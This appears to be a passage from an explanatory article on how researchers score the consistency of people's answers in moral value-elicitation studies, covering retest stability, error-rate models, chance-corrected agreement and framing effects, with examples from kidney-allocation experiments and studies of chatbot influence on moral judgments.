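# Measures of moral consistency in value-elicitation studies

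## Value-elicitation studies and what a consistency score measures

A value-elicitation study asks people structured moral questions to infer what they value. Health economists run such studies to learn whom the public would treat first when money or organs are scarce. Computer scientists run them to build software whose decisions reflect the moral views of the people it affects, and some now run them to find out how a conversation with an AI system influences those views. Moral questions have no agreed correct answers, so researchers often score the answers for consistency rather than accuracy. They may check, for example, whether a participant gives the same answer a week later or when the question is reworded.

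Each question in such a study is called an item. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only kidney available for transplant. In one item, Patient A would gain 10 years of life and has one elderly dependent, while Patient B would gain 20 years and has no dependents. The patients also differ in weight, expected working hours and time on the waiting list. Answers split almost evenly, with 53% for A and 47% for B.

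### Four ways to ask

Reduced to years and dependents, the same choice fits four common answer formats.

| Format | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which patient should get the kidney? | A or B |
| Rating | From 1 (very weak) to 9 (very strong), how strong is each patient's claim? | Two points on a scale |
| Matching | How many years would Patient B have to gain for the two claims to be equal? | A number of years |
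| Willingness to pay | How much extra tax would you pay for a programme that treats one more patient like A? And like B? | Two sums of money |

Pairwise choice is a standard format in research on AI. The researcher collects dozens of choices from each participant and fits a statistical model to them, often the Bradley-Terry model. This model gives every feature of a patient a weight, adds up the weighted features into a priority score, and assumes that

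ln(P(choose A) / P(choose B)) = score(A) − score(B).

The researcher then interprets the fitted weights as the participant's values. If one dependent counts for as much as ten years of life, patients A and B have equal scores, and the model predicts that the participant will pick each half the time.

A single pairwise choice shows which patient a participant ranks higher, but not by how much. Ratings show the strength of a preference, but each participant interprets the scale in their own way. Matching produces an exchange rate between two goods, here years of life and having a dependent. Researchers can find this rate by adjusting one quantity until the participant has no preference. In the time trade-off, which *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis* lists among the "indifference methods", participants choose between living the rest of their life in a given state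 of health and living a shorter life in full health. The researcher changes the length of the healthy life until the two options seem equally good.

Willingness to pay expresses all values in money. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for an Australian study of health gains in children, lists willingness to pay, discrete choice and matching as the three most common ways to estimate the social value of health gains for different groups of patients. The protocol describes willingness to pay as less suited to decisions in a publicly funded health system. The amounts participants give also depend on what they can afford.

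### Why researchers score consistency

A choice between two kidney patients has no answer key. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about dilemmas in family life, work and friendship, the researchers repeatedly told participants that no answer was right or wrong. Researchers can still check whether a participant's answers fit together. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who puts equity ahead of efficiency one day and says the opposite the next, although nothing relevant has changed. An observer with no opinion about hospital policy could see that the two answers do not report one stable preference, but would not know which policy the doctor prefers, if either. A consistency score applies this check to many items, so researchers can calculate it without deciding which answers are right.

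Studies of AI-assisted reflection particularly need a consistency score because they must compare something before and after the reflection. One recent tool, the AI Reflector, is a chatbot instructed to stay neutral while it asks people what they know, what they assume and how an opponent might reason. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested it in an experiment with 1,173 people and scored the quality of the group discussions that followed.

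When someone reflects alone and then answers moral questions, how far their answers move is a poor measure of progress. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who shifts from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after a brief chat. The person may have reconsidered, or may have grown tired, yielded to social influence or deferred to an interlocutor who seemed authoritative. Deliberate persuasion also moves answers. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments shifted them for two weeks.

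People's answers can shift even when nobody intends to change them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) instructed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to support participants' reasoning without recommending a decision. Participants who chatted with the models afterwards gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones than participants who read a fixed AI-written text. One task later, the difference had nearly disappeared.

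Consistency looks like a fairer outcome measure, since participants can become more consistent whichever way their views move, or if they don't move at all. Using it assumes that people who understand their own values better contradict themselves less. This is plausible, but consistent answers can also be poor ones. Timing is also a problem. If a chat can shift someone's priorities for the length of one task, a retest straight after the chat may produce a different score from one the next day.

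### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when researchers repeat it under the same conditions. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what researchers take it to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid.

If Patient A always appears on the left, a participant who wants to finish quickly and always clicks left will choose A every time. These answers are perfectly reliable but provide no evidence of what the person values. Boerstler and colleagues guarded against this by randomly swapping the patients' sides between presentations, so that someone who always clicks left would choose A only about half the time. Randomizing the sides does not catch every shortcut. A participant who looks only at the waiting list to save effort will still answer the same way each time, and the researcher may conclude that this person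 cares about nothing else.

### Four causes of inconsistent answers

A flip is a change of answer between two presentations of the same or an equivalent item, as when a participant assigns a kidney to Patient A on Monday and to Patient B on Thursday. Flips can have several causes.

The participant may simply have made a mistake at any of the steps needed to give the same answer twice. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018) point out in *TEMAP2.R* that a person has to read and remember the information, weigh it, compare the options, remember the decision and make the right movement to record it.

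The participant may instead value the item's options almost equally. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney patients in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* One of them, choosing between a patient with a dependent and another who would live longer, said that "the positives and negatives cancel each other out here" and decided by waiting time. Someone in that position could choose differently on another day without any change in their values.

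A flip can also reflect a real change of view, and a study that counts it as an error lowers the participant's score for reconsidering. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while they were explaining their opinion. One had said that a patient's capacity to work after the transplant should not matter, and then began to use it as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

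Finally, the participant may have no settled view to report. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as holding several priorities, each with its own authority. A choice between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers sets two strong priorities against each other, and a person forced to choose may answer arbitrarily. A close call also feels hard, but one more year of life for Patient B should be enough to decide it. The extra year does little for someone who cannot say at all how years of life compare with a dependent's needs. Missing information can have a similar effect. Several interviewees wanted to know more about the patients before deciding, and a person who fills such gaps with different assumptions on different days will give different answers.

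A flip looks the same in the data whichever of the four causes produced it, so researchers can't identify the cause from any single score. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions of kidney-allocation choices and still found the causes hard to identify for any one person. For example, some participants relied on fewer patient features over the sessions, which could mean fatigue or a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

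Some apparent inconsistency comes from the way questions are asked. A person may want kidneys to be distributed in fair proportion across social groups, so who they think should get one kidney depends on who gets the others. A study that presents one pair of patients at a time omits this information. Flanigan and Si show that a researcher who assumes each choice is independent can mistake such a principle for noise. They also suggest letting people say they cannot decide, which in their simulations considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences.

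### The error rate and the chance benchmark

A simple model lets researchers estimate how much of the inconsistency is momentary. It assumes that a participant has an underlying preference on each item and that each answer departs from it with probability e, the error rate, which lies between 0 and ½. To estimate e, the researcher presents an item twice in one short session, with other items in between, on the assumption that the preference itself stays put for that long. The participant flips when exactly one of the two answers is an error, so

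P(flip) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, works through an example in which 100 people choose twice between the same two gambles. Sixty-five choose A both times, 15 choose B both times, and 20 switch. If e is the probability that an answer is an error, setting 2e(1 − e) equal to 0.20 gives e = 0.113. The error rate is about 11%, lower than the 20% flip rate, because each pair of answers offers two chances to err. A received 75% of all answers, but the model estimates that about 82% of people really prefer A, which is the value of p that solves 0.75 = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

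The model implies that switches from A to B should be as common as switches from B to A, and the example fits this, with ten of each. Five in one direction and 20 in the other would be evidence against the model. An extended version has two error rates per item, one for people who prefer A and one for people who prefer B.

A researcher who has estimated e can look for changes of view between sessions. Suppose the same 100 people flip 20% of the time within a session and 26% of the time when the two presentations are a week apart. Someone whose preference has changed will flip 80% of the time, and everyone else 20%. The extra flips are what one would expect if a tenth of the group had changed their minds.

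Slips, close calls and arbitrary answers to unresolved conflicts all raise the error rate e, so it cannot distinguish among them. A high e on one item may reflect a hard question rather than careless participants, which is a reason to estimate e separately for each item. A low e does not mean that the underlying preference is sensible. Birnbaum warns against reading "true" preference as "correct" preference, and reports two highly self-consistent participants who chose a plainly inferior gamble 60 times out of 60.

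Under this model, a short test is also unreliable. A participant with e = 0.10 flips on 18% of items on average. On a test of five items, each presented twice, this person has a 37% chance of no flips and a 22% chance of two or more. Two people with the same error rate could therefore score 100% and 60%, and one person could get those two scores before and after a chatbot session that had no effect.

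A score also needs to be compared with a chance benchmark, the score that random or mindless answering would get on the same items. This benchmark is often higher than it looks. Response stability, for example, is the share of repeated presentations on which a participant gives their own most frequent answer, and it runs from 50% to 100% when an item has two options. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer averages 75% over two presentations, because the two tosses agree half the time, and about 62% over ten. A stability of 75% is therefore no better than chance with two presentations, but well above chance with ten.

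Some researchers build the benchmark into the score. Keswani and colleagues, who compared statistical models of each participant's choices in different sessions, took the observed agreement between two models, subtracted the agreement expected by chance, and divided by the most that the difference could have been:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two models each predict "Patient A" for 80% of pairs, they will agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). An observed agreement of 84% then gives a score of 0.5 after correction for chance.

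The main consistency measures differ in what the researcher changes between one answer and the next:

- Test-retest stability varies the time: the participant answers the same item again, minutes or weeks later.
- Paraphrase invariance varies the wording and keeps the meaning.
- Transitivity and the consistency of graded trade-offs vary the set of comparisons, to see whether one ranking could produce all the answers.
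- Tests for preference reversals vary the method of asking, for example a choice first and a price later.
- Scope sensitivity varies the amount at stake, such as the number of lives.

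## Test-retest stability

The most direct check on a participant's consistency is to ask the same question again. Psychologists do this routinely when they develop a questionnaire, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that most researchers who elicit moral preferences for AI systems ask each question only once. These researchers cannot know whether participants would have answered differently on another day. Researchers who do repeat their questions score the answers in several ways, and the same participants can appear more consistent under one scoring method than under another.

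### Ways to score repeated answers

The most common stability score for ratings is the correlation between the first and second answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and psychologists often regard 0.70 as adequate by convention. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, added scores that are easier to interpret. They asked people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person's death would save five others. In one, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a sixth for the organs. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither". Any change of rating counted as a shift, and a change that crossed the midpoint counted as a reversal.

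A correlation and a reversal rate can give opposite impressions of stability. Suppose five people rate a dilemma 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a week later rate it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Everyone has moved two points towards "should not", yet the correlation is 1, because it depends only on how people's ratings compare with each other. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would miss the effect of a chatbot that shifted everyone's ratings by the same amount. Suppose instead that four people give ratings of 6, 6, 7 and 7, and then 6, 7, 6 and 7. The correlation is 0, although nobody has come close to changing sides.

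Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data contain a milder example. The surgeon dilemma had the fewest reversals (8%), but its correlation was only 0.61. A dilemma about smothering a crying baby to save a group in hiding had more reversals (12%) and a higher correlation (0.74). This is probably because most participants firmly opposed killing the surgeon's patient. When people give nearly the same answer, small changes in their ratings at the end of the scale are enough to lower a correlation.

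For choices between two options, Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues used response stability, the share of a question's presentations on which a participant gives their more frequent answer. A participant who answered by tossing a coin would average 62% over ten presentations rather than 50%, because ten tosses split evenly only about 25% of the time. The average would be 66% with six presentations and 59% with 20.

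Response stability is easy to confuse with the flip rate, which compares only two presentations. For a participant with an error rate e of 0.10, the flip rate 2e(1 − e) is 18%, while response stability over ten presentations is about 90%. The same participant could therefore be correctly described as 18% inconsistent or 10% unstable.

The chance-corrected agreement introduced earlier is Cohen's kappa. The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Someone who answers "should not" to 90% of dilemmas in each of two sessions would give matching answers on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²) even if the two sets of answers were unrelated. An observed agreement of 84% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.11, or (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82). For someone who gives each answer half the time, the same 84% gives a kappa of 0.68.

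The correction for chance can also be harsh. A participant who opposes the sacrifice in all 20 dilemmas in one session and in 19 of them a week later has 95% agreement but a kappa of 0, because the agreement expected by chance is also 95%. If the participant had opposed all 20 again, kappa would have been 0/0, which Keswani and colleagues count as perfect agreement. Under that convention, one changed answer can lower kappa from 1 to 0, so raw agreement is worth reporting alongside it.

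All these scores use only the repeated items. To include the other items, a researcher can fit a statistical model to each session's answers, use each model to predict the participant's choices in a large set of comparisons, and calculate how often the predictions from two sessions match. The match rate depends on how well the models fit as well as on the participant's consistency, so it is harder to interpret.

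### How stable moral judgments are

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people to rate the same dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart. They analysed data from 288 participants in the first two waves and 241 in the third. Between the first two waves, correlations for individual dilemmas ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 and averaged 0.66. About half of all ratings changed, typically by two points. An average of 14% of participants reversed their judgment, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and their ratings moved by more than three points. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Between the second and third waves, the average correlation rose to 0.74 and reversals fell slightly to 12%.

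Just over half of the participants reversed at least one judgment, most of them on only one dilemma, so a few careless people did not cause all the reversals. Psychologists sometimes use one dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not. If they used an average dilemma from this study, they would classify about one person in seven differently a week later.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, concluded that sacrificial dilemmas are not atypical in their stability. Rehren had expected them to be unusually unstable, since they are designed to be hard, and compared them with two questionnaires that ask how far people agree with general moral statements, such as "You have an obligation to help those who have helped you". Correlations ran from 0.46 to 0.83 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and from 0.66 to 0.87 on the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire,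 and were 0.67 and 0.74 for the dilemmas. Reversal rates were also similar, at 10% to 20% for the moral foundations items and 12% to 14% for the dilemmas.

This conclusion is less secure because the retest intervals differ. Participants reversed their judgments of the dilemmas after one week about as often as people reversed their answers to the moral foundations items after one year or two and a half years. Judgments of the dilemmas may therefore be less stable than answers to the items. Alternatively, most reversals in both data sets may be momentary noise, which would be about as common after a week as after a year.

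A person's general moral outlook can be steadier than their answers to single items. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a method that estimates three tendencies from a person's answers to many dilemmas. Each dilemma comes in four versions, which vary whether acting does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the action. In a study of American online workers by Luke and Gawronski, scores one month apart correlated at 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences and 0.84 for sensitivity to norms. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when a score combines many answers, which helps explain why these correlations are higher than those for single dilemmas.

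The third tendency, a general preference for inaction, had a retest correlation of only 0.41. Gawronski and Ng attribute this partly to its low internal consistency, meaning that the answers that made up the score correlated only weakly with one another, even within one session. A low retest correlation can therefore result from an unreliable scale as well as from changes in the people tested.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues found the same overall correlation of 0.66. But Helzer and colleagues averaged each participant's yes-or-no answers over five dilemmas before computing the correlation. An average of five answers should be steadier than a single answer, so the matching figures may not mean that individual answers were equally stable in the two studies.

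### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Boerstler and colleagues repeated their items far more often. In two studies, participants made 60 choices between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six items recurred in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers meant three of the six to be uncontroversial and three to divide opinion.

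In Study Two, response stability was 99% or higher on each uncontroversial item and between 86% and 88% on the controversial ones. In Study One, where patients were described by four features instead of five, stability was somewhat higher on the items meant to be controversial, from 90% to 95%, but only one of those items really divided opinion. Stability varied widely between participants. On each controversial item in Study Two, between 15 and 23 people gave the same answer every time, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six items.

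Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with more people and fewer sessions. They repeated six items twice in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They analysed the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%.

| Study | Participants analysed | Times each item appeared | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
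| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 of 461 (241 in the third wave) | 2 or 3 | 8–20% reversals between the first two waves |
| Boerstler and colleagues, Study One | 19 of 30 | Up to 10 | Up to 1% instability on uncontroversial items, 5–10% on the others |
| Boerstler and colleagues, Study Two | 52 of 82 | Up to 20 | Up to 1% instability on uncontroversial items, 12–14% on controversial ones |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 of 1,410 | 6 to 10 | 6–20% instability |

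The last column mixes two kinds of score. A reversal is a difference between two answers, while instability is the share of answers that differ from the participant's usual one. If a participant's response stability is s, the probability that two randomly chosen answers differ is about 2s(1 − s). By this formula, and given the averages and standard deviations in Study Two, two answers by the same person to a controversial item would differ roughly a fifth of the time. That puts the kidney choices at the upper end of the range for the dilemmas, although their instability of 12–14% looks close to the dilemmas' average of 14%. This comparison is still rough, because people judging the dilemmas could also answer "Neither".

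### Easy and hard items

The choice of items can change a stability score more than the choice of participants does. In Study Two, average stability was 93% across all six repeated items but about 87% across the three controversial ones. Adding six more items as easy as the uncontroversial ones would have raised the overall average to about 96% with the same participants. Two studies' averages are therefore comparable only if their items are about equally hard for their participants.

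Boerstler and colleagues tested several explanations for the instability on harder items and found that haste was not the cause. Participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one controversial item. Average stability stayed at 92% when the researchers counted only answers that took nine seconds or more. Accidental choices do not explain much either. After each choice in Study Two, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and let participants go back, which they did less than 2% of the time.

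The best predictor of instability was how close the choice was for the participant. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices to get a priority score for each patient. On the controversial items, the difference between the scores correlated at 0.43 with response stability. The number of features on which the patients differed mattered less. In one uncontroversial item, the patients differed on all five features, but stability was still 99% because four of the differences favoured the same patient.

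Keswani and colleagues varied how evenly eight features were split between patients. Stability was highest when seven of the eight favoured one patient and lower when they were evenly split. It was also lower for participants whose choices reflected many features. Someone who decides by a single feature rarely faces a conflict between features, so following a simple rule can produce a high stability score.

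Researchers could raise stability by dropping the hard items, but they would lose the answers that reveal most about a person's values. If everyone prefers the patient who would gain more years, has more dependents and has waited longer, their choice does not show how they trade years of life against dependents. Boerstler and colleagues point out that only close calls show this. People may change their answers to such items only because they are indifferent, so low stability there is a reason to repeat the question or offer a "no preference" answer.

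### Agreement between models of separate sessions

Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on all 60 choices from each of a participant's sessions. Each model predicted the winner of every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in Study Two. With random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, the models from two sessions of the same participant agreed on 80% of pairs on average.

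Part of the 20-point shortfall from full agreement arises because 60 choices are too few to determine anyone's policy. The researchers therefore also simulated participants who never made an error and who applied fixed rules in a fixed order: favour the patient who has waited longer, then the one with more dependents, and so on. Models of their sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs, so more than half of the shortfall would have appeared even with perfectly consistent answers. A real person with a more complicated but equally consistent policy might be harder to model and score lower still.

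Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of different participants agreed nearly as often, on 73% of pairs. The six-point gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the researchers trained the models for different participants on all of each person's sessions, but trained the models for the same participant on single sessions, with far less data. Still, other evidence suggests that the gap is modest. In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026), people's answers on a reasoning test were closer to their own retest answers than to other people's, but whether two sets of answers came from the same person explained only a small part of the variation in distance.

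Keswani and colleagues measured the agreement between session models, corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa, and found that it fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but errors at a constant rate would not produce a trend, so some participants' priorities seem to drift over days.

Participants who scored high on response stability usually scored high on session-model agreement too (the correlation was 0.65), but about a quarter of the 404 were above the median on one and below it on the other. This can happen when a person changes their answers to the six deliberately hard items but applies much the same priorities to the other choices, or when they answer those six consistently but change how they weigh considerations in the rest.

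### Memory and dropout

Participants who remember an earlier answer may repeat it without reconsidering the question, which raises every stability score. The risk is greatest within a session. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong left about a week between waves and changed the characters' names, matching them for gender, ethnicity and length. The kidney researchers hid the repeated items among dozens of others, changed the order of the features and randomly swapped the patients' sides. Even so, some participants in Study Two saw the same pair of patients 20 times in two weeks and may have recognized it. The precautions can also create instability, since a participant may change their answer because of the new order rather than the passage of time.

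Language models can be retested without memory affecting the result, because a model that receives a question as a fresh request has no memory of its last answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that when identical moral questions were sent again, Claude Haiku gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. A model called Luna gave the same answer 85.6% of the time after three to 14 days. Luna ran at a setting that makes its answers partly random, and a flip rate of 14% corresponds to an error rate of about 8%. Random variation alone can therefore make a model about as changeable as people are in their judgments of sacrificial dilemmas.

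Dropout can raise stability scores too, if the people who leave a study are less steady or less attentive than those who stay. The kidney studies lost many people, and nobody knows how stable their answers would have been. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only participants who had given at least half of the 600 answers requested. Of the 1,410 people who started Keswani and colleagues' study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 of these completed three sessions and 132 completed all five.

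Rehren's thesis and the later article with Sinnott-Armstrong allow one check on whether dropout affects the stability estimates. Both use the same data, but the thesis includes only the 241 people who completed all three waves, while the article's figures for the first two waves include all 288 who completed those two. The average correlation is 0.67 in the thesis and 0.66 in the article, and the average reversal rate is 14% in both, so excluding the other 47 people made almost no difference. The comparison doesn't cover people who left after the first wave, and it may not apply to the kidney studies, which took much more of their participants' time.

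Missing sessions also distort response stability scores. A participant who answers by coin toss averages 66% over six presentations and 62% over ten, so participants with fewer sessions get slightly higher scores by chance. Uneven dropout between groups would be a bigger problem in an experiment on AI-assisted reflection. If long chats drive away impatient participants who also answer carelessly, the chatbot group will look more stable than the control group even if the chats changed nobody's answers.

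### Telling noise from a change of view

A considered change of mind can lower a stability score more than noise does. Suppose a participant favours Patient A in five sessions, decides that time on the waiting list should count for more, and favours Patient B in the next five. Their response stability is 50%, the lowest possible score and well below the coin-tosser's average of 62%. The order of the answers distinguishes this participant from a coin-tosser, because the participant changed answers once in nine successive pairs of sessions, while a coin-tosser would do so four or five times.

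With only three sessions, a researcher can check whether people who changed their answer later changed it back. If all flips are errors, exactly half of those who flip between the first and second sessions should return to their first answer in the third. This follows from the error model. A flip and a return occur when only the second answer is an error, or when the first and third are, which gives

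(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

Suppose people answer a two-option question three times, their views stay fixed, and each answer has an independent probability e of being wrong. A share 2e(1 − e) should then change their answer between the first and second rounds, and half of those should return to their first answer in the third, whatever the value of e. If people instead change their minds once, for good, and make no errors, none of them should return. If the share who return is between zero and one half, that suggests a mixture of error and real change.

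Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used this logic to test whether people had changed their judgments for reasons, assuming that such changes tend to last. They found that the changes generally did not last. Participants who had reversed a judgment between the first two waves had almost five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third. Noise would produce this pattern, and a few people who wavered constantly could also produce much of it. Others may therefore have changed their minds for good, but the result suggests that lasting changes were not the main source of reversals.

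Another method compares flips within a session, which Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, treat as errors, with flips between sessions, which may also reflect changed preferences. Let W be the flip rate within a session, B the flip rate between sessions, and c the share of underlying preferences that changed in the meantime. A participant whose preference has changed gives different answers unless exactly one of the two is an error, so

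B = W(1 − c) + (1 − W)c, and therefore c = (B − W) / (1 − 2W).

The flip rates in the earlier example, 20% and 26%, give c = 0.10. The estimate is imprecise in small studies. With 100 people and a single item, the six-point difference has a standard error of about six points and could easily be due to chance. Memory can also bias the estimate. If participants recall their answers within a session but not a week later, W will be too low and c too high.

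There is evidence that preferences change over time, at least in choices between gambles. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca report that people agree with their earlier answers more often when little time has passed. Boerstler and colleagues (Study Two) and Keswani and colleagues presented items twice per session, so their designs allow a comparison of agreement within and between sessions for moral choices. But their stability scores pool the answers from all sessions, which combines momentary errors with changes between sessions.

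Even a good estimate of c does not show why preferences changed, but a later retest can rule out effects that fade quickly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants first judged a set of dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed 20 dilemmas with a language model instructed to take a particular moral approach, and two weeks after that they judged the original set alone again. An effect still present at the last test is unlikely to be noise, but it could equally reflect lasting persuasion or better understanding.

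Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons, since choices alone do not show why someone changed. Self-reports also have limits. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's last wave, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. These people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two waves, barely more than their share of the group, and some of them had not changed any of their ratings.

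## Rewording, framing and presentation order

Researchers can test consistency by changing a question in a way that should make no moral difference and checking whether the answer changes. A paraphrase gives the same facts in different words, such as "has been on the transplant list for longer" instead of "has waited longer for a kidney". A valence frame describes the same outcome positively or negatively, as lives saved or as lives lost. Researchers can also swap the two options on the screen or change the order of the cases. Psychologists call the resulting changes in people's answers framing effects, although some reserve the term for effects of wording.

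### Scoring one participant

For items with two options, the simplest score is the flip rate, which is the share of reworded pairs on which the participant changes their answer. A participant who changes their answer on four of 20 pairs has a flip rate of 20% and a paraphrase invariance of 80%.

A consistency score for ratings also needs to reflect the size of each change. In the largest experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The researchers added up the differences between the two ratings in each pair, for a total between 0 (fully consistent) and 25. The average in the first round was 5.2, about half the 9.7 expected from random answers. Two random ratings on this scale differ by about 1.9 points on average, and the score adds up five such differences.

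With valence frames, the direction of each change matters too. Suppose a participant answers 20 items in both frames. On five, they take a gamble only when the item mentions deaths, and on two, only when it mentions rescues. The flip rate is 35%. But random errors should produce changes in both directions about equally often, so the net shift of 15 points, (5 − 2) / 20, is a better measure of the frame's effect.

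Researchers can measure the effect of option order by counting how often a participant picks the option on the left. If the sides are random, someone who attends only to the content will do so about half the time. The effect of case order is harder to measure in one person, because a participant can see a case for the first time only once. Many studies therefore give different orders to different groups, which reveals the average effect but not who is susceptible to it. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) point out in *Order effects in moral judgment* that the order of the facts within a single case could also influence judgments.

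### Comparing paraphrases with exact repeats

A participant who changes their answer after a paraphrase may have reacted to the new wording, but might also have changed it if asked the original question again. The flip rate on exact repeats shows how often that happens. If participants flip on 20% of paraphrased pairs and on 18% of items repeated word for word after the same interval, only 2 percentage points are left for the wording to explain. Reporting the 20% alone would make the effect of wording look ten times as large as it was.

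The error model gives a slightly larger figure. Its formula for changes of preference between sessions also works for changes between wordings:

c = (0.20 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 0.03.

On this estimate, the rewording changed the underlying preference in about 3% of cases.

An effect this small is hard to detect. If flips are independent, the difference between the two flip rates has a standard error of about 12 percentage points for one participant who answers 20 pairs of each kind. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 3,000 pairs of each kind. Researchers could collect these from 150 people who each answer 20 pairs of each kind, but they could not identify which people were sensitive to wording.

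Memory can bias the comparison, because participants are more likely to recognize an exact repeat than a paraphrase. The flip rate on exact repeats will then be too low, and wording will look more important than it is.

A clumsy paraphrase can also make people flip more often without changing their preferences. If people err on 5% of their answers to the original wording and 15% of their answers to a longer, harder-to-read version, they will flip on 9.5% of exact repeats of the original but 18.5% of pairs that mix the two wordings. A researcher can discover this by repeating the longer version too. People will flip on 25.5% of those repeats, and the average of the two repeat rates, 17.5%, is close to the rate for mixed pairs.

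### How far frames move groups of people

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same options described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second.

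Other changes of wording have much smaller effects. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had 740 people judge 15 acts on a nine-point scale, where higher ratings meant stronger disapproval. Each participant rated all the acts on a single adjective, and the average ratings were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Where the adjective made a difference, it changed how strongly people condemned an act but did not move the average across the midpoint of the scale. The order of cases mattered more. The average rating for a set of trolley problems was 3.73 when the mildest case came first and 4.90 when it came last.

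Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, dispute O'Hara and colleagues' conclusion that researchers can compare studies that use different moral terms. They asked each of 660 people to judge sacrificial dilemmas in several moral terms, and varied whether the text called the act legal, called it illegal or left its legal status open. Legal status affected judgments of impermissibility nearly twice as much as it affected any other judgment. This difference appeared when the researchers grouped the data by participant but not when they grouped them by dilemma, so it is not firmly established. If it is real, a person who calls an act wrong but permissible may be using the words correctly, and a consistency score that treats "wrong" and "impermissible" as paraphrases would count that answer as inconsistent.

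The broadest evidence on valence frames comes from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. It reports each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.50 in experiments that showed each frame to a different group. If people's inclinations follow a bell curve, an effect of this size is enough to produce a 60–40 split under one frame and 40–60 under the other.

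The effect is probably smaller than the published studies suggest. There were fewer small studies with weak effects than expected, and many results were just inside the conventional threshold for statistical significance. This pattern would arise if journals preferred positive results or if researchers adjusted their analyses until they got one. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to stand in for the missing studies, the average effect fell to 0.22, equivalent to splits of roughly 54–46 and 46–54.

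Even the corrected figure does not describe moral judgment in general. About 85% of the effects in the main comparison came from the disease problem or a variation on it, and the original version had a larger effect (0.55) than all other scenarios together (0.46). *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996), an early study of other dilemmas, found effects of wording and order, but they were not always large and did not always appear. Still, framing research has held up well. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts it with research on priming (the supposed influence of barely noticeable cues on judgment), which had major replication failures.

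### From group differences to individual people

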